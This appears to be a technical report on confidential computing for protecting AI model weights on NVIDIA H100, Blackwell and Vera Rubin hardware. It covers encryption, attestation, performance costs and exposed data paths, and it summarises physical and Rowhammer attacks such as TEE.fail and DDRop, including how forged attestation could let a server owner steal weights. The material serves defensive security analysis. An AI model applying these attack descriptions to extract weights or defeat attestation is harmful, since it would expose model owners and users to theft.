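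where K is the key, i + 1 is a 32-bit number, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The recipient computes the same AES output and applies ⊕ again, which gives back P_i.

If two messages used the same key and IV, an observer could combine their ciphertexts to cancel out the AES output and learn where the messages differed. Using a new IV for each message prevents this, and gives the same tensor a different ciphertext each time it is sent. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA's software can replace the key automatically so that the IVs do not run out.

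This encryption alone does not prevent tampering. Flipping a bit of C_i flips the same bit of P_i, so the host could change a weight without being able to read it. GCM therefore adds a tag, a short checksum that the sender computes from the key, the IV and the ciphertext. The recipient recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Although NVIDIA calls the tag a digital signature, it cannot prove to an outsider what the company sent to the GPU, because both ends use the same secret key and either could have produced the tag.

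The IV also defeats replay. The driver and the copy engine each keep their own count of messages, and the recipient uses its own IV instead of accepting one from the sender. Suppose the host saves message 41 and its tag from the bounce buffer. When the driver sends message 42, the host replaces it with the saved copy. The copy engine computes a tag with IV 42, but the driver made the saved tag with IV 41. The tags don't match, so decryption fails.

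The same check detects a host that swaps two messages or skips one, but it cannot make the host deliver anything.

### 44 session keys

The keys come from the SPDM session that the driver opens with the GSP, the GPU's management processor, during start-up. The driver and the GSP use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and both compute the same secret. The host relays these values but cannot work out the secret from them. Gu and colleagues list all the keys that the two sides derive from it on an H100:

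| Part of the GPU | Traffic | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands from the driver, and replies | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers to and from the driver | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults | 2 |
| SEC2 | Commands and data from user programs and drivers | 4 |
| SEC2 | Instructions to erase memory | 2 |
| Copy engines | Data to and from the GPU | 32 |

The H100 has eight logical copy engines. Each has four keys, one per direction for user programs and one per direction for the operating system's drivers, for a total of 32. Several channels can share an engine and its keys, but each channel has its own message counts. The company's tensor is encrypted with one of the eight keys for data that user programs send to the GPU.

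With separate keys, a user program that leaks its own key does not expose the drivers' traffic. They do not protect against a malicious kernel driver, because the kernel driver negotiates the secret from which all 44 keys are derived.

The SEC2 processor can decrypt and check data but cannot encrypt it. All six of its keys therefore protect traffic sent to it, and its replies to the driver are unprotected.

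### The protected region and the register firewall

The CPR takes up most of the GPU's memory. Once a compute engine has accessed the CPR, the hardware blocks any attempt to access memory outside it and raises a fault. Copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it on the way. A faulty or malicious GPU kernel therefore cannot write the weights directly to memory that the host can read.

Researchers had proposed TEEs for GPUs years before NVIDIA sold one. Gu and colleagues describe two early designs. Graviton (2018) changed the GPU's command processor, which receives work from the driver. Its designers could not modify NVIDIA's proprietary hardware, so they tested the idea by emulation. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between the CPU and GPU, but did not protect that connection or the GPU's memory from hardware attacks.

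NVIDIA kept Graviton's basic approach of enforcing isolation inside the GPU, and as the manufacturer it could change the chip and its firmware. Its own products already included a precedent, a protected memory region that stops programs from copying decrypted films. A trial version for Ampere GPUs kept data secret but not code, and protected neither from alteration. The H100 was designed to keep both data and code secret and to protect both from alteration.

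CC mode also restricts the host's access to the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. The host normally reads and writes these registers through a range of addresses called BAR0, but in CC mode a firewall called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of them. NVIDIA also blocks the host's direct access to the CPR.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte range four bytes at a time, first with CC mode off and then with it on. Each scan made 4,194,304 reads:

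| Result of the read | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hides a great deal, but 1,042 fields still returned values. The host needs some registers to manage the GPU, and NVIDIA does not publish what most of them do, so outsiders can't tell whether all 1,042 are harmless. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what these registers are for and why they must stay accessible. The scan tested only reads, so it does not show which registers the host can still change.

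Server administrators can also reach the card through the baseboard management controller, a small computer used to monitor and repair the server remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that in CC mode the controller can obtain only general information about the card's health. CC mode also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection.

### Six paths between the VM and the GPU

The tensor's route is one of several between a confidential VM and an H100. Gu and colleagues identified six types of data path and examined what a hostile host could learn or change on each. They used the same server and tracing methods as in their study of the boot sequence, with one H100 attached to a VM protected by SEV-SNP. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as an attacker would. Their two test VMs ran drivers 550.54.15 and 570.86.15, so later versions may behave differently.

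| Path | Protected | Exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and sizes |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | Timing that depends on size |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory, which moves data between processor and GPU automatically | Data and most commands | SEC2's command queue and completion signals |
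| Erasing memory | Commands, against alteration only | The commands and the completion signals |
| CUDA programs | Unknown | Unknown |

The commands to the GSP expose the most information. The driver encrypts each command but leaves its header readable, along with the pointers that mark the next command to read or write. An attacker can find these through the table that lists the queue's addresses. The table always starts at the beginning of a 4,096-byte page, and its first entry is its own address, so the attacker can check the first value of each page in memory until one matches that page's address.

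The headers reveal when the driver is sending commands. If a command takes up more than one slot in the queue, its size often reveals its type. An attacker could change the pointers so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands. Gu and colleagues present this as a possible partial loss of integrity and do not describe a working attack. They recommend encrypting the headers and pointers as well as the commands.

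The timing leak is smaller. Over the lifetime of one VM, the researchers recorded 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host watching the command queue could therefore distinguish a large transfer from a small one. NVIDIA could prevent this by making every request take the same time, or by adding random delays. Large tensors normally travel through the copy engines, so we can infer little from this experiment about what their timing reveals.

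SEC2 cannot encrypt, which weakens both unified memory and memory erasure. With unified memory, the host can alter the queue SEC2 uses to find its commands. The host could point SEC2 to commands the host wrote, but SEC2 should reject them because they lack a valid tag. SEC2 uses its authenticated commands to set up 16 pairs of better-protected channels, which carry the main work. Those channels keep their queues in the CPR and encrypt whatever they place in shared memory.

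The driver authenticates its memory-erasure commands to SEC2 but does not encrypt them, which reveals when an erasure happens but not what the memory contained. The completion signal is a greater concern because the host could forge it before SEC2 has finished, and the driver might then reuse memory that still contains old data. The GPU separately wipes its memory at the reset between tenants, so a forged signal would not by itself expose one tenant's weights to the next. Gu and colleagues recommend stronger protection for this channel and for SEC2's queue in unified memory.

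The company cares most about the CUDA path because it carries the weights, the users' prompts and the GPU kernels, but outsiders can examine this path least. Gu and colleagues ran a test program and saw CUDA's closed-source driver request keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and call encryption functions. This is consistent with NVIDIA's description, but they could not trace the data from start to finish and could only infer how CUDA should protect user data, GPU kernels and their arguments, launch settings and command queues. The company must therefore trust NVIDIA's claim that CUDA encrypts all of these correctly.

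Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper gives no response from the company. They observed one improvement in newer drivers, which have two keys reserved for erase commands. Earlier drivers authenticated those commands with a key also used for other SEC2 commands. One of the two new keys, for encrypting data, was still unused, so NVIDIA may intend to encrypt the erase commands later.

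### Memory protected by packaging

AMD and Intel processors encrypt a confidential VM's memory, but the H100 does not encrypt its own, so the weights inside the CPR are unencrypted. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor, which NVIDIA considers secure against everyday physical attack tools. An attacker can fit an interposer, a small circuit that observes or disturbs traffic, between a server's processor and its removable memory modules, but the H100 has no socket for one between its processor and its HBM. Leaving the HBM unencrypted lets the GPU use its full memory bandwidth in CC mode.

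NVIDIA's documents differ on how much physical protection this provides. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper includes basic physical attacks, such as interposers on PCI Express or the processor's memory bus, in the design's scope but excludes "sophisticated" ones. NVIDIA's blog post introducing the feature lists physical attacks as in scope without this limit, while its *Trust & Threat Model* excludes them altogether. The white paper's version best fits the H100's design, which encrypts data on PCI Express but depends on AMD's or Intel's protections for the processor's memory bus.

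A sophisticated attacker might open the package and probe the connections to the HBM. The CPR's access rules would not stop this, because they control requests made through the GPU, not signals read directly from its wiring. Gu and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope, arguing that the dense packaging makes them difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This assumption is reasonable for most cloud administrators, but weaker for a wealthy owner who wants one valuable model and can afford to ruin several GPUs to get it.

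### Rowhammer on GPUs

Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory through software alone, also work on some GPUs. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The same tests produced none on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

The attacks became much more serious in 2026. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips on an A6000 to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which control what memory each program can access. This let an ordinary program read and change all the GPU's memory, steal a language model's weights, and then take over the host. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), an attack called GeForge also took over a host, using an RTX 3060.

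NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits and detects double ones. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) defeated this defence in *GPUThor*. With ECC off, they increased the rate of flips to between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four workstation cards. With ECC on, they could still take over a host from an A6000, because three flips close together can make ECC "correct" the data to a wrong value. Finding usable flips took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

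None of these results shows a successful attack on a data-centre GPU in CC mode. GPUThor produced no flips on the HBM cards its researchers tested, and the H100 uses HBM3, which has additional error correction inside the memory chips. This is encouraging but not proof of safety, because the researchers designed their access patterns around GDDR6. Lin, Yan and colleagues list the effect of CC mode on their attack as unknown, and point out that NVIDIA says in a security notice that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected by Rowhammer.

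CC mode makes it harder for the host to start such an attack, because the H100 is assigned to one confidential VM and the host lacks the session keys needed to submit authenticated work to it. The more likely attacker is someone who can already run code inside the VM, such as a customer of a service that accepts users' GPU programs. If that person found a way to flip bits in HBM, encrypting the link to the processor would not stop the attack, because their program would already be running on the GPU.

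## Confidential computing across several GPUs

The H100's ordinary CC mode assigns a single GPU to a confidential VM, but the largest models do not fit on one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, which take up about 397 gigabytes at one byte each. NVIDIA's B200, from Hopper's successor generation, Blackwell, has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights alone need at least three B200s.

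GPUs that run a model together exchange data constantly. In tensor parallelism, a common way to split a model, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. If the company splits its tensor of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns across eight GPUs, each GPU gets 512 rows and produces a partial result of 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). An all-reduce operation then adds the eight partial results and gives every GPU the total. These numbers depend on the users' prompts, so an attacker with access to the traffic may learn something about the prompts by reading it, and can change the model's answers by altering it.

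The GPUs in a server exchange this data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. NVIDIA rates it at 1,800 gigabytes per second on Blackwell, or 900 in each direction. The GPUs could instead send the data through the confidential VM's bounce buffers, which already carry encrypted data, but Asad and Grunseid measured that route at about 10 gigabytes per second in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A confidential system for large models therefore has to protect NVLink itself.

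### Hopper: eight GPUs with unencrypted links

NVIDIA's first multi-GPU mode is Protected PCIe. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it works only on air-cooled Hopper servers with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic. All eight GPUs are assigned to one confidential VM. Data still passes encrypted between the VM and the GPUs through bounce buffers, but NVLink traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted.

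Data crosses NVLink unencrypted, so the switches handle readable data and the tenant has to trust them as well as the GPUs. A full check covers the processor's report and the evidence from twelve other devices. It should also confirm that these devices are connected only to each other, because an unverified device on NVLink could read the partial results. Someone with the right equipment could also read data by tapping the NVLink wiring.

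Protected PCIe has shipped, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list of supported combinations for running confidential containers, includes it for the H100 and the H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100.

### Blackwell: encrypted NVLink

Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic between up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM, so someone tapping the link sees only ciphertext. The verifier still needs an attestation report from every GPU, because encryption doesn't protect data sent to a GPU running malicious firmware.

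The encryption rules out some features. Asad and Grunseid note that CC mode blocks multicast, in which a switch copies one GPU's message to several others. Programs that rely on multicast have to send the data another way.

This mode has also shipped. NVIDIA lists the B200 for use with one GPU or several, and *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, also from NVIDIA, adds the newer B300. For confidential containers, every GPU in the server must be in CC mode and belong to the same virtual machine, so a customer whose model needs three GPUs in an eight-GPU server has to take all eight.

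NVIDIA's documents are less clear about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that it does. But they are describing both Hopper and Blackwell, and Hopper does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, so the phrase cannot be taken literally. Elsewhere in the white paper, they describe both generations as decrypting data on its way into protected memory and then computing with it. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what CC mode encrypts includes only PCI Express transfers, the command channel and NVLink.

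Like the H100, Blackwell probably controls access to its memory without encrypting it. A tenant worried about an attacker who can open the chip's package should assume that the attacker can read the weights inside.

### Vera Rubin: a whole rack as one TEE

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it describes as a single security domain containing 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat goes further and reports that the rack encrypts every bus. NVIDIA says the rack "protects" the GPUs' memory, which could mean encryption or only access control.

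The Vera CPU makes this possible. NVIDIA's earlier rack, the Grace Blackwell NVL72, also links 72 GPUs over NVLink, but NVIDIA lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace CPUs and supported on Vera. Vera is NVIDIA's own Arm processor, so the CPU evidence will no longer come from AMD or Intel. NVIDIA will vouch for the CPUs, GPUs and switches, and a tenant will lose the limited reassurance of having two manufacturers.

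If each processor signs its own report, a verifier has to check 108 reports per rack, not counting the switches. With so many reports, false alarms like those that affected the H100 on Google Cloud become a bigger problem. If each chip had an independent 1% chance of a false mismatch, about two racks in three would fail. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 84% of respondents reported problems with validating attestation.

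*Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) describes a Vera Rubin rack running OpenAI workloads at an NVIDIA laboratory in July. This does not show that the rack's confidential mode was on, and NVIDIA's product page gives no date for customers to start using that mode.

### Confidential computing without a virtual machine

In October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets an AI developer run its own software directly on a rented server, without the cloud provider's hypervisor. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also extended its confidential-computing support to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors. Google Cloud is adding support on its Grace Blackwell machines, and Cohere plans to use the bare-metal option in its Model Vault service.

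Support for CC mode on Grace Blackwell is puzzling, because the mode has until now depended on a confidential VM and Grace cannot run one. Neither Sina's report nor NVIDIA's product page explains what protects the data in Grace's memory. Removing the provider's hypervisor eliminates one source of attack, but the provider still has physical access to the server and usually controls its management hardware. Until NVIDIA explains the design, a tenant should not assume that a Grace-based rack protects weights as well as a server with SEV-SNP or TDX does.

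### Letting the GPU into private memory

Bounce buffers are slow partly because software has to encrypt the data. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core encrypts data for each GPU at a time. Using 16 threads instead of one slowed transfers to the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second.

IDE and TDISP, the PCI Express standards for encrypting a link and admitting a device to a TEE, move this work into hardware. Intel's implementation for its processors is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. In outline, a GPU would join a confidential VM like this:

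1. A trusted component on the processor's side opens an SPDM session with the GPU and collects its certificates and measurements. Under TDX Connect the TDX module oversees this process, and under SEV-TIO the PSP's firmware does.
2. The trusted component sets up matching encryption keys in the GPU and in the processor's PCI Express port. From then on, IDE encrypts the data on the link and detects any packets that someone has altered, removed or replayed.
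3. The trusted component tells the GPU to lock its configuration, including the address ranges that it will use with this virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine obtains the GPU's evidence and a description of the locked configuration. It checks them itself or sends them to a verifier.
5. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the trusted component starts the connection, and the processor lets the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.
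6. If the host later changes a locked setting, the GPU enters an error state and stops handling confidential data. The virtual machine has to go through the checks again before using it.

The processor still limits which memory the GPU can reach. The TDX module does this by controlling the page tables for the GPU's accesses, while AMD's hardware checks those accesses against the Reverse Map Table.

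Direct access also requires more trust in the GPU. With bounce buffers, a GPU running malicious firmware receives only what the virtual machine sends it, but with TDISP it could read or change any private memory that the virtual machine has opened to it. A mistake in attestation could therefore do more harm.

The processor and the GPU must both support the standards, and any PCI Express switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this in one passage as an option for Blackwell with compatible processors and drivers, and in another as a future feature. The second description has proved more accurate. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system, which had recent Intel Xeon processors and B200s. Anyone renting a Hopper or Blackwell GPU in late 2026 should therefore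 expect bounce buffers unless the provider can show otherwise.

### What works in late 2026

| System | GPUs in one TEE | Traffic between GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1 | None | Shipped |
| H100 or H200 with Protected PCIe | 8 | Unencrypted | Shipped |
| B200 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Shipped |
| B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Supported, according to NVIDIA |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 1 | None | Shipped |
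| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Not specified | Not specified | Support announced in October 2026 |
| Rubin NVL8 with x86 processors | Not specified | Not specified | Support announced in October 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat | Announced, with hardware running in NVIDIA's laboratory |

For confidential containers, NVIDIA lists AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. Other services support different combinations. Google Cloud, for example, pairs the RTX PRO 6000 with AMD's newer Turin processors. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that support changes quickly, so a tenant should check the exact processor, GPU, firmware and driver before renting.

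### The cost in performance

Asad and Grunseid compared confidential and ordinary runs on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. Each pair of runs used the same GPUs, disks and model files, and differed only in the GPUs' CC setting and whether the virtual machine was a TDX trust domain. They restarted the system between runs because earlier work could leave a GPU in a state that distorted the results. One early run without such controls showed a 16% loss on a workload where the true figure was 2%.

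Both authors work for Confidential.ai. Its name suggests that it sells confidential computing, so it would probably benefit from low overhead figures. Their study measured only performance and did not test whether the protections work.

They put the loss at under 1% to about 3% for well-configured inference (running a trained model), 30 to 40% for stock software and 10 to 13% for training on eight GPUs. The individual results vary more:

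| Workload | GPUs | Effect of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | 1 | Between 0.2% faster and 0.6% slower |
| 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | 4 | 1.5% lower throughput |
| The same model, long answers | 8 | 2.8% and 3.6% lower in two sessions |
| The same model, short answers | 8 | 14.4% lower |
| 8-billion-parameter model, stock software | 1 | 34–39% lower |
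| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 8 | Steps take 13% longer |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters | 8 | Steps take 11% longer |
| Training the 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit | 8 | Steps take 24% longer |

The headline figure for training leaves out the 8-bit run. The single-GPU figure of under 1% also comes from a favorable case. Across different prompt and answer lengths, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

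Computation on the GPU runs at almost full speed. On a single GPU, much of the delay comes from submitting work. With confidential computing off, submitting one GPU kernel took 3.45 microseconds. With it on, the commands took an encrypted path and each submission took 15.7 microseconds. If generating a token takes n submissions, the added time is roughly

n × (15.7 − 3.45) = 12.25n microseconds.

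In a test with the serving program vLLM, n was about 185, so the formula predicts an extra 2.27 milliseconds. The measured time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. The formula was less accurate in a synthetic test with 181 submissions, where it predicts an extra 2.2 milliseconds but the measured increase was 3.7. The figure of 12 microseconds per submission is therefore closer to a minimum. The researchers measured about 31 microseconds per submission when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode.

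A CUDA graph reduces this overhead by recording a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can submit them together. In the synthetic test, it cut the overhead from 3.7 milliseconds to 0.09.

The stock version of SGLang, another serving program, lost 34–39% for a different reason. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts work on the next one. Under CC mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removes almost all of this loss. NVIDIA describes the same fix, but Asad and Grunseid found that it was not yet standard in the released serving programs.

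Encrypting NVLink slows communication between GPUs, and software can reduce the slowdown but not remove it. In an all-reduce test on four GPUs, the rate fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of about 16%, although the paper gives it as 10%. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

The effect on a whole workload depends on how much time the GPUs spend exchanging data, which is a lot in training. In inference, reading the prompt requires large all-reduces, but generating each token requires only small ones, so the loss for the 229-billion-parameter model fell from 14.4% with 256-token answers to 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

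NVIDIA reports similar results for Qwen3.5-397B on B300s. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 configurations, and only two reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises. Both studies come from organisations with an interest in reporting a small loss. A loss of a few per cent is probably acceptable to the company with the weights, provided it uses patched software.

### Training across racks

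The largest training runs use far more GPUs than one rack holds. A run on 10,000 GPUs would need 139 Vera Rubin racks, and the network between the racks lies outside each rack's security domain.

GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. CC mode on Blackwell blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data has to go from the GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU, passing through bounce buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on performance.

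As a rough calculation, suppose many eight-GPU servers train the 41-billion-parameter model together, each on different data. After every step, they have to combine their gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients total 82 gigabytes, or about 10 for each GPU in a server. With the usual method, each GPU sends nearly twice its share, which takes about 0.4 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second network link but at least 2 seconds at the bounce buffers' 10 gigabytes per second. A confidential training step on one server took 15.8 seconds, so the extra delay would be noticeable, although software can hide part of it by sending gradients while the GPUs are still computing.

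TDISP could restore the direct route if the GPU and the network card both supported it. The servers would still have to attest to one another before sharing anything. Otherwise, an operator could add a compromised server to the group and collect the weights from it.

### Other accelerator makers

AMD makes AI accelerators as well as SEV-SNP processors, so it could supply both ends of a confidential connection. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* contrasts AMD's Helios rack, which is built on Meta's Open Rack Wide specification, with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin. According to the article, NVIDIA designs confidential computing into every component, while AMD prioritizes open standards. This difference in emphasis does not show that Helios lacks confidential features.

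Google's private AI service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on Google's TPU accelerators, and Apple built its own service, Private Cloud Compute, on processors it designs. NVIDIA lists its GPUs and confidential computing as part of the expansion of Apple's service. Both services aim to protect the people who use their AI features, whereas a company running its model weights on someone else's hardware needs protection as a tenant.

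## TEE.fail and DDRop: attestation forged from the memory bus

A GPU in CC mode normally depends on a confidential VM, whose memory is in ordinary modules plugged into the server's motherboard. Someone who can open the server can fit an interposer between the processor and one of those modules. Encryption is supposed to make the interposer useless to an attacker. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, steals an attestation key from an Intel server by observing the encrypted traffic. DDRop, published by another group in September 2026, falsifies a TDX launch measurement by blocking some of the traffic.

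### The price of encrypting a terabyte

Intel's original SGX, built for PCs, defended its memory against both kinds of interference. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel dropped these defences when it moved SGX to servers and raised the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

A server processor computes the ciphertext for address a as

C = E_K(a, P)

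where P is the data and K is the key. This encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both work this way.

Suppose a confidential VM keeps one word at address 40, which says whether a certain user may download the company's weights. With invented, shortened ciphertexts, the memory might look like this:

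| Time | Address | VM writes | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | allow | 7F3A |
| 2 | 40 | deny | C219 |
| 3 | 40 | allow | 7F3A |
| 4 | 41 | allow | 05BE |

An observer on the memory bus can't decrypt 7F3A, but can see that the VM wrote the same word at times 1 and 3. If the observer knows the user had access at time 1, they know the user has it at time 3. With enough known cases, they can build a dictionary that translates ciphertexts into data. Each address needs its own dictionary, because "allow" has a different ciphertext at address 41.

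The same memory also lacks freshness protection, so an old value can pass for a current one. Suppose the company withdraws the user's access at time 2, but an attacker stops the write from reaching the memory module. Address 40 still contains 7F3A, which decrypts to "allow", so the user can keep downloading the weights. TDX's cryptographic integrity mode doesn't detect this, because the old data matches its old authentication code.

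A processor can fix both weaknesses by keeping a counter n for each block of memory and increasing it with every write. It then computes the ciphertext as E_K(a, n, P) and includes n in the authentication code. Writing "allow" twice gives two different ciphertexts, and old data fails the check because its code was computed with an old n. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from physical attacks, notes that SGX on PCs resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write.

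The counters are hard to store. If every 64-byte block needs a 7-byte counter, 512 megabytes of memory needs about 59 megabytes of counters, and a terabyte needs about 120 gigabytes. That is too much to keep inside the processor, so the counters have to go in the same exposed memory, where they also need protection from replay. Reading one block can then require reading several others to check it. Intel has discontinued SGX on PCs, partly for performance reasons.

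### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on servers with older DDR4 memory came first. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed one of them, WireTap, in September 2025. Intel (2025) describes it as a passive attack that builds a dictionary of ciphertexts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that stealing an SGX signing key takes under 45 minutes. The researchers used forged SGX evidence to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and received the secret from which the network's nodes derive their keys.

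Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory accesses, so it can corrupt or replay encrypted data as well as read it. KU Leuven says the attack hardware costs less than 50 euros. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers.

Neither attack extended to TDX, whose processors use DDR5. The newer memory runs faster, and its redesigned commands block the redirection that Battering RAM relied on.

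### TEE.fail: one stolen key, any number of quotes

The WireTap team extended its passive attack to DDR5 within a month. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on the attack, using second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for watching a memory bus at about $170,000, and some companies that relied on TEEs had argued that only well-funded laboratories could carry out such attacks. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which a server's owner already has.

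TEE.fail targeted the provisioning certification enclave on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon. This Intel program holds the machine's PCK, the key that links a TDX quote to Intel's root certificate. The enclave runs in memory with deterministic encryption, and the researchers recovered the key by observing a single signing operation. The machine had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's verification can return, so the attack did not depend on a missing security update.

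The stolen PCK let the team sign false quotes on any computer. According to the Ritual essay, one forged TDX quote had nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate. A careful tenant would reject that quote because its measurements don't match the reference values, but an attacker could just as easily forge one with the approved values.

The other checks don't help much either. The forger signs after receiving the nonce, so the quote is fresh, and a minimum version number doesn't exclude a fully patched machine. Intel can revoke the stolen PCK, but only after someone discovers the theft, and a forged quote looks the same as a real one.

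Chuang and colleagues tested this on BuilderNet, a group of servers that use TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. According to the Ritual essay, they used a non-production instance. A malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

Secret's validators all share one master key, which the team could have obtained by forging a quote. Instead, they watched the memory of Secret's own enclave, recovered one node's private key and used it to get the master key. Securing Intel's own enclaves would therefore not have stopped them, because the same technique can extract secrets from a program inside a genuine, correctly attested TEE.

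### A genuine GPU report on an unprotected server

The GPU result builds on the forged TDX quotes. Phala Network's dstack is a development kit for running containers in TDX, and applications can combine it with NVIDIA's confidential computing. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own in two applications, a host for Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents that run code) and a front end for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection.

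The report was genuine, but it described a GPU in another machine. The researchers did not extract an NVIDIA key, forge an NVIDIA signature or break into a GPU in CC mode.

A server's owner could use forged attestation to steal a company's model weights. The company's verifier sends a nonce to the server, which supposedly has a trust domain and an H100. The owner returns a forged TDX quote with the approved measurements and a public key of the owner's choice, together with a genuine report from a protected H100 elsewhere. Every signature is valid and every measurement matches, so the key-management service sends the model key to an ordinary server, where the owner decrypts the weights.

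A genuine quote shows that the company's own measured software is running, so the company can rely on that software to request the report from the GPU that is actually attached. If the quote is forged, the company has no evidence that its software ever ran, and the GPU's report can't provide that evidence.

### DDRop: writes that never arrive

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the missing freshness instead. The team comes from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers claim that this is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

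The parts for this DDR5 interposer cost $159. It runs the memory at full speed, while earlier ones had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice. The attacker needs one brief visit to the server and can do the rest through software.

TDX depends on the TDX module's writes reaching memory. AMD's security processor had the same dependency, which attackers exploited by diverting its writes inside the chip. When the TDX module adds a page to a trust domain's secure page table, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the module uses a page that still contains data the attacker chose. The attacker's own trust domain can then access any physical address in the server's memory.

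What the attacker can do from there depends on the integrity mode:

| Outcome | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Read a victim's private memory | Demonstrated | Not demonstrated |
| Switch on debugging in a victim's trust domain | Demonstrated | Prevented |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own trust domain | Demonstrated | Still possible |

In the default mode, the attacker can corrupt the victim's settings but can't choose their new values, because the victim's data is encrypted with a different key. The corrupted settings decrypt to random noise, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. Once it is on, the hypervisor can copy the victim's memory in plaintext and then restore the original settings. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change. If the victim had a GPU, the copied memory would probably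 include the driver's session keys, which would let the host decrypt the traffic between the victim and the GPU.

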